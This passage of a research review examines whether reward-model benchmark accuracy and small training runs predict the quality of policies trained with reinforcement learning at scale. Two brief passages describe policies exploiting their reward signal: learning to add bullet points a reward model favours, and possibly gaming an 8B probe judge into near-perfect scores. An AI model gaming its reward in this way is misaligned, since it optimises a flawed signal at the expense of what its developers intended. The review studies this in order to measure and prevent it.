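Two studies from 2024 had already questioned benchmark accuracy, with designs that make them hard to compare. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on data with a different share of flipped labels. They treated each one in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as learned ones, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated what share of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

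share = (gold score after training on the learned model − starting score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting score)

If the gold score starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 under the gold model but 2.5 under the learned one, the learned model's share of the possible gain is 75%. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The correlations also describe a favourable case, because all ten reward models and the policy had the same starting point and the reward models differed only in random label errors. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

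How well a benchmark predicted the trained model's performance depended on which answers it paired. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer was most informative for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer was most informative for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy soon writes answers near the top of the gold model's range, where the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Ratings and comparisons differ most on close pairs, so a benchmark full of obvious mistakes would hide the difference between them.

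Taking the benchmark's answers from the policy itself brought no consistent benefit. The rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own outputs trained policies poorly. The results probably differ because flipped labels make a reward model worse at judging answers from any model, whereas the reward models Razin and colleagues studied had learned from different models' outputs and were good at judging different things.

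Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used the question-answering data from Wu and colleagues' work on fine-grained feedback and trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped the training at different points to get reward models whose accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance and from 64 to 77 per cent for factuality. They then trained T5 policies of three sizes with PPO. In each task, the highest-scoring policy was trained with a reward model from the middle of the accuracy range.

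The evidence for this claim is weak. Other reward models graded the policies, and they were only 70 to 78 per cent accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test. Picking a single winner is also a problem, because if ten reward models trained equally good policies and chance decided which policy scored highest, the most accurate reward model would lose nine times out of ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the winning reward models encouraged the policy to explore by giving more varied scores. That fits their results for relevance, but for factuality the winner's scores varied less than those of the most accurate reward model.

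### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

A benchmark also gives full marks to a reward model that picks the better answer for a bad reason. This is easiest to observe in generative reward models, because they write out their reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
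| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |

The same eight-billion-parameter policy was trained twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On a set of independent tests, the policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

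To judge the reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model had identified the same decisive difference. In one of their illustrations, someone describes freezing during a presentation. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points. A reward model that prefers it for the bullet points gets the benchmark question right, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to add bullet points. Their alternative measure, the *fidelity score*, counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reason are right:

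fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this gives 0.747 × 0.41 = 0.31. Qwen3-14B gets 0.741 × 0.60 = 0.44.

Across seven reward models used to train policies, policy performance had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with fidelity. This gap is limited evidence that fidelity is the better predictor, because there were so few models and their accuracy ranged only from about 73 to 76 per cent. Most of the gap comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Two of the remaining six models had also been trained to give sound reasons, by a method that closely resembles the fidelity score. The experiment clearly shows that a reward model can match another on three benchmarks and still ruin the policy trained with it.

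It also contains a comparison of feedback designs with trained policies. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of each generative reward model on the same pairs with the same settings. One earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only if its reason matched the reference as well:

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 57.6 |
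| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 59.7 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 61.7 |

Feedback on reasons improved the policies by about two points at both sizes. The same change raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 0.2 and 0.8 points, which a researcher would probably have dismissed as noise. But a language model wrote most of the reference reasons, and the study reports no error margins for the policies, so the result needs to be repeated with reasons written by people.

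Frick and colleagues had also checked PPE against trained policies, but they trained those policies with DPO. As Lai and colleagues point out, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. The policy doesn't generate new outputs in response to the reward model's scores during training, so it has less opportunity to learn that bullet points raise its score.

### Larger reward models

Larger reward models usually score higher on benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the best score from 72.8 to 76.1 for reward models based on Llama Instruct and from 68.2 to 72.2 for those based on Tulu SFT. However, *RewardBench 2* used none of the larger models in its PPO runs. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter reward models produced better policies than 8-billion ones under all three training methods, by 1.0 to 2.0 points, but the 32-billion model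 produced the worst policy.

In August 2026, a much smaller reward model did well. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with four billion parameters to answer science questions, using GRPO and a checklist for each question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model considered satisfied. Some judges wrote "yes" or "no". Others were *probes*, small linear classifiers that read the answer off the internal state of a frozen language model. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for the judges and also graded the final policies, which started from a score of 0.232:

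| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, with about a tenth of the judging time. The probe was also much more accurate on the fixed answers, so in this case accuracy on those answers predicted which policy would be better. The lead is uncertain, because each policy was trained in a single run and tested on 100 questions, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap.

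The 8-billion-parameter probe is the real exception, since it was the most accurate judge but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from the end of its training run. Every answer had received a reward above 0.95, and the average standard deviation of rewards within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion probe. This looks like the low variance that Razin and colleagues warned about, but it may also be a result of training, if the policy had learned to write answers that the probe scored as nearly perfect. On the separate test questions, one of this policy's answers contained repeated formatting debris, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Measuring the variance at the start of training would help show whether the reward was flat from the beginning or the policy had exploited it.

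Accuracy on pairs can also miss effects on abilities that the pairs don't test. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tried reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for RLHF on their reasoning models. They found that RLHF improved reasoning as well as agreement with preferences, partly because it made the answers less verbose. A developer who wants better reasoning would have to measure reasoning in the trained policy.

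### How large a difference a benchmark can detect

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because the studies compared different sets of reward models. When some reward models are barely better than guessing and others are good, benchmark scores predict both best-of-n and PPO results, because a reward model that has learned nothing is useless for either. The correlations of 0.87 and 0.64 come from sets with a wide range of quality. When all the reward models are decent and come from the same lineage as the policy, the differences between them largely disappear after PPO. When lineage, prompts or score gaps also vary, they can outweigh accuracy and reverse the ranking.

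Most feedback designs that developers seriously consider will produce decent reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models trained on ratings and on preferences scored only 0.3 points apart on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues' nine matched reward models ranged from 76.2 to 85.9 on that benchmark, yet the policies trained with them using PPO finished within 1.2 points of each other. With policies this close, a lead of even several points on RewardBench doesn't show which design would train the better policy. The PPO runs were short and covered one policy size, so longer training might separate reward models that looked equal.

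Lineage mismatch is less of a problem when comparing designs than in a public ranking, where each entry may have a different base. A researcher normally trains every reward model from the same base, so any mismatch affects all of them. It can still matter if it affects one design more than another. She can guard against this by starting the reward models from the policy she intends to train and collecting feedback on the prompts she intends to use.

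She can also check the gaps between scores before training. If she samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from her own policy and scores them with each design's reward model, she can calculate both the reward variance and a best-of-16 result. She needs to put the scores on a common scale before comparing variances, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. If a reward model is accurate on the benchmark but gives most of the 16 answers nearly the same score, its design is worth testing in a short training run before she rejects or adopts it.

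## Small training runs checked against larger ones

To measure how often the option that wins a small experiment also wins at a larger scale, researchers have to train many models at several sizes. They have done this most systematically for pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns to predict the next token. A corpus stays the same whatever the size of the model trained on it, and the small runs differ from the large ones in little but scale. Small comparisons of feedback designs often also replace the annotators, the policy and the training method, so the success rates for pretraining data don't apply to them. The way of measuring those rates does apply, as do some of the reasons for failure.

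### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The corpora were well-known collections of web text and versions of them filtered, mixed or deduplicated differently. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. The plan was to train each on 100 tokens per parameter, but at the smaller sizes the researchers stopped the second and third runs early if they became too expensive. They ranked the corpora by the average score of each one's three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests, and treated that ranking as correct. They then calculated decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs in which the same corpus scored higher at a smaller size and at 1 billion parameters.

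Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus in about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs of 25 corpora, leaving about 60 mistakes. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent of pairs. Each of these models needed about 2 per cent of the compute of a model with 1 billion parameters.

Some of the 60 may not be real mistakes. For some corpora, scores on most individual tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at the largest size. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, so even the larger runs can't reliably show which of two similar corpora is better. Choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good corpora also does a developer little harm, but decision accuracy counts that mistake the same as choosing a much worse corpus.

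The success rate depended heavily on which test the researchers wanted to predict:

| Test | How well small models predicted the better corpus |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | Consistently, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target |
| MMLU (exam questions) and ARC Challenge | Well, with much less compute than HellaSwag needed |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | Poorly at first, then steadily better beyond a certain amount of compute |
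| SocialIQA (social situations) | Unreliably at every size |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Near chance, except from unfinished versions of the largest models |
| HumanEval and MBPP (programming) | Near chance from test scores, about 80% from the likelihood of correct answers |
| Two mathematics tests | Near chance from either measure |

Likelihood helps because it can show that a small model has improved even when it gets no more answers right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 after training on one corpus and 0.03 after training on another, while a wrong answer gets 0.10 both times. Accuracy is zero in both cases, but the model has learned more from the second corpus. Using likelihood, Magnusson and colleagues predicted which corpus was better more than 80 per cent of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming tests, with 0.01 per cent of the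 target model's compute, roughly what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters.

Two later papers refined this idea. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured the probability a small model assigned to reasoning written by a much stronger one, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model predicted with high confidence. This gave a decision accuracy of 80.8 per cent on the same 25 corpora, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. At the smallest size, 3.7 million parameters and very little training, ordinary test accuracy did no better than chance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used several such statistics, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. These statistics ranked the corpora as well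 as ordinary test scores did, and needed about 10,000 times less compute.

One measure of a reward model is the average probability it gives to the answer that people chose. This might reveal differences between feedback designs before accuracy does. But reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons score answers on different scales, and doubling every score changes the probabilities without changing how the answers rank. A researcher would first have to rescale each model's scores using held-out comparisons, then check that the measure predicts the quality of trained policies.

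Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to choose a test before paying for large runs. They divide the spread of scores across models by the random variation within one model's run:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ (highest score − lowest score) / standard deviation over the last checkpoints

A test's signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores across models divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Across tests, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. A test with scores from 40 to 46 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 12, while one with scores from 30 to 50 and a standard deviation of 4 has a ratio of only 5, despite its wider spread. Variation over the last checkpoints closely tracked variation between seeds, so a single run gives a useful first estimate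 of the noise.

### Ranking at one size against fitting a curve

Extrapolation ought to have an advantage over ranking at a single size, because a single size can't reveal that one corpus will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions of it. Their standard version first fits a curve for each corpus that predicts the model's loss L from the compute C, and then a second curve that predicts test accuracy from the loss:

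L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The method uses smaller models to predict each corpus's accuracy at 1 billion parameters, then picks the corpus with the highest prediction. None of its eight versions made better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small size with the same compute. Even when it used every size below the target, the standard version's predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, which is enough to reverse the order of many close pairs. Ranking at one size probably benefits because much of the error from using a small model is common to all the corpora and cancels when they are compared.

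Simple ranking worked well, which implies that the curves for different corpora crossed fairly rarely or only by small amounts. Yet the measured curves crossed often, and Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. A better extrapolation method could therefore still outperform simple ranking.

### When the learning rate picks the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same learning rate for every corpus at a given model size. The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's weights, and developers normally tune it for the data they have chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the small experiment should identify the corpus that will be best after tuning.

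They trained GPT-2 Small, with 125 million parameters, on a filtered web corpus called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. At one common learning rate, DCLM produced the better model. A slightly higher rate reversed the result. To explain this, they consider the effect of a single update with learning rate η:

fall in loss ≈ η × a − (η² / 2) × c

Here a measures how well the update from the training data matches what would help on the validation data, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction of that update. Suppose corpus X has a = 4 and c = 30, and corpus Y has a = 3 and c = 10. At η = 0.05, X lowers the loss by 0.16 and Y by 0.14. At η = 0.12, Y lowers it more than X does, by 0.29 compared with 0.26.

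To fix this, they train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. The second term contains η squared, so it almost vanishes, and the ranking depends on a, which they find more stable across model sizes. The formula doesn't fully justify this fix, because a tiny rate favours X in the example, even though Y lowers the loss more (by 0.45, against 0.27 for X) when each corpus gets its own best rate.

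Wang and colleagues support the remedy with a theorem about random-feature models, a simple kind of network in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate small enough, it very probably ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would, which they use as a stand-in for a large, well-tuned model. The theorem does not account for the new features that language models learn during training, so the evidence for the remedy is mainly experimental.

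Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs on 23 corpora, with models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the larger models separately for each corpus. At the usual learning rates, the corpus rankings from three kinds of small model each had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from the tuned GPT-2 Large. At rates below 10⁻⁴, all three correlations rose above 0.92. The correlation between the rankings from GPT-2 Small and a tuned model with 1 billion parameters exceeded 0.95.

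The study also measured how much a wrong choice raises the loss. Suppose a developer tries only the top few corpora from the small experiment at full scale and keeps the best. With the usual learning rates, the resulting loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best corpus overall, while tiny learning rates kept the gap consistently small. For a developer who can do two or three full-scale runs, this gap is a more useful measure than decision accuracy.

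A tiny learning rate may not suit reward models. They start from a pretrained language model, and a tiny rate could leave them so close to it that they learn no new features, which is also a weakness of experiments with frozen embeddings. Ratings and comparisons also use different losses, so a rate that is tiny for one may not be for the other. Tuning the rate separately for each design is safer, and it is practical for small reward models.

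### Leads that last in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the most extensive evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who fitted a curve with a ceiling to each training run. In one of their clearest reversals, a larger batch learned more slowly but had a higher fitted ceiling. The ceiling was a pass rate of 0.610 with the usual batch of 768 answers per update, and 0.645 with 2,048. On the fitted curves, a run with the usual batch has made 70 per cent of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and a run with the larger batch only 15 per cent. A researcher who stopped there would choose the smaller batch. Allowing longer answers had a similar effect.

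Khatri and colleagues ran one training recipe three times and got performance ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. In their early experiments, the choice of loss function and numerical precision changed the ceiling by more than that. How they averaged the loss, scaled the rewards and selected prompts mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

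The benefit of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe. It made little difference in the final recipe at 8 billion parameters, but helped again on a larger model. A feedback design tested with a poor reinforcement-learning recipe could similarly gain or lose a lead once the recipe improves.

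Extrapolation works only if the fitted curve has the right shape. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half of their longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Their S-shaped curve predicted 0.645. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before the curve flattens. Up to that point, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well, and it has no ceiling. The paper reports reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable ones in coding and planning. A short run can therefore predict the next stretch of training but may not show which method has the higher ceiling.

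A change in model size can also reverse a ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics. Five of the methods ran at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Learns from | Correct at 1.5B | Correct at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | Pairs of answers | 52.2% | 81.4% |
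| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | Pairs of answers | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | Pairs of answers | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Only one of the ten pairs, IPO and KTO, has the same winner at both sizes, so the decision accuracy is 10 per cent. Comparing DPO with KTO is close to comparing two feedback designs, because DPO uses pairwise choices and KTO uses binary labels. KTO leads by 2.1 points at the smaller size, though that gap is only about twice its standard error, and DPO leads by 3.6 points at the larger size.

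Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters comes from formatting, because Li counted an answer as correct only if it had the required format. A more lenient count would add 3.9 points to supervised fine-tuning's score and subtract 4.9 from SimPO's, shrinking the gap between first and last place from 9.4 points to 0.6. Li also used one learning rate for every method, which Wang, Wu and colleagues warn against. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only small added sets of weights, but a check at 3 billion parameters suggests that this mattered little.

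Small models can be reliable for a different purpose, diagnosing why a large training run failed. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shrank mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They grouped similar experts and kept one from each group. Cutting DeepSeek-V3.2 from 256 experts per layer to 16 reduced the compute for a training step from 426.7 processor-hours to 12.8, a factor of 33.

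They then deliberately introduced two faults, one that made the policy's recorded probabilities less precise and one that skipped the updates to the policy. The reduced models showed the same symptoms as the originals, and these changed in the same direction over time but by different amounts. That is enough for diagnosis, since a policy that never updates is easy to spot. Comparing feedback designs is harder because they differ by much less. Removing experts also changed the models a great deal. The reduced DeepSeek model solved 58.5 per cent of grade-school problems, compared with 95 per cent for the original, so its training could easily favour a different design from the original's.

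### How more labels can reverse a result

Experiments with feedback can also be too small in the number of labels. Suppose that after training on N labels, reward models order this share of held-out pairs wrongly:

error with design A = N^(−0.20)

error with design B = 2 × N^(−0.28)

B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Labels | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
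| 5,800 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

These invented curves cross where N^0.08 = 2, at N = 2^12.5, or about 5,800 labels. A leads at 1,000 labels but falls behind after the crossing, so running more seeds at 1,000 would only make a researcher more confident in A. Real designs also seem to improve at different rates. In the simulated control tasks of Metz and colleagues, ratings and descriptions lost more than comparisons when the datasets shrank.

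Measuring both designs at 1,000 and 4,000 labels would reveal the trend if the measurements were exact. A's error falls by 24 per cent between the two and B's by 32 per cent, and extending both curves to 100,000 labels correctly puts B ahead. But if the researcher measures B's error at 4,000 labels as 0.211 instead of the true 0.196, the extended curve predicts an error of 0.102 for B at 100,000 labels, and she chooses A. With 1,000 test pairs the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a miss of 1.5 points is common, though it would be rare with 10,000 pairs.

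The crossing point also depends on label prices. If a label for B costs twice as much as one for A, the same money buys half as many, and the curves cross where A has 2^16 (65,536) labels. With a budget that buys 100,000 labels for A, B would still win, but only narrowly, with 0.097 against A's 0.100.

### A validation study for feedback designs

No published study appears to have compared several feedback designs at small scale and then checked the ranking with full-scale training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies scale as such a study would, training reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. But all the labels are pairwise comparisons, so it does not compare types of feedback. The number of prompts also grows with the number of labels, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest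 dataset covers only two prompts.

A fuller study could compare six designs, such as ratings, approval labels, pairwise choices, graded comparisons, attribute scores and marked faults. Separate groups of people would judge the same outputs, with equal paid hours for each design and three sizes of annotation budget. Using fewer designs would make agreement between small and larger runs hard to interpret, because it could more easily arise by chance. A random ranking of four designs gets at least five of the six pairs right about 17 per cent of the time, while a random ranking of six designs gets at least 12 of the 15 pairs right about 7 per cent of the time.

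Each reward model would need its own search over, say, five learning rates, judged on held-out human labels rather than on the final policies. The penalty for straying from the starting policy also needs tuning, since PPO in *AlpacaFarm* needed a penalty ten times larger with human labels than with simulated ones. Three seeds at the small sizes would show how much the results vary. At full scale, the researchers could train one policy per design and repeat one of them twice to estimate the noise. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, only gaps of about 3 points or more between single runs are trustworthy.

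The costs reported for *RewardBench 2* and Olmo 3 allow a rough estimate, if the cost of training at other sizes grows in proportion to the number of parameters:

| Model size | Reward models | Policies | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 270 | 66 | 8,500 |
| 8 billion | 270 | 66 | 68,000 |
| 32 billion | 30 | 8 | 64,700 |

The total is about 141,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $280,000 at two dollars per hour. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Annotation would add $180,000 if the largest budget covered 100,000 labels for each design at the $300 per 1,000 that Dubois and colleagues paid. Slower kinds of feedback would yield fewer labels for that money.

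Once the full-scale policies exist, other researchers can test shortcuts against them. They could repeat the comparison with simulated annotators, frozen embeddings or best-of-n sampling, changing only one thing each time. The decision accuracy of each version would show which shortcuts make the comparison least reliable. People would have to judge the final policies, and there should also be a second measure that favours neither ratings nor comparisons, such as the share of factually correct answers.

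Researchers should choose which outcomes to measure and how to word their conclusions before the main runs. Sagtani and Garg (2026) did this in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study that cost $8.69 in compute. After a pilot changed their question, they wrote down the new one, set aside tasks the pilot had not used, and agreed that a null result would apply only to 60 training steps at the chosen learning rate. On familiar kinds of task, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 0.22 points (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), so they reported no detectable gain at that scale. They trained each model only once, so the interval covers variation between tasks but not between training runs.
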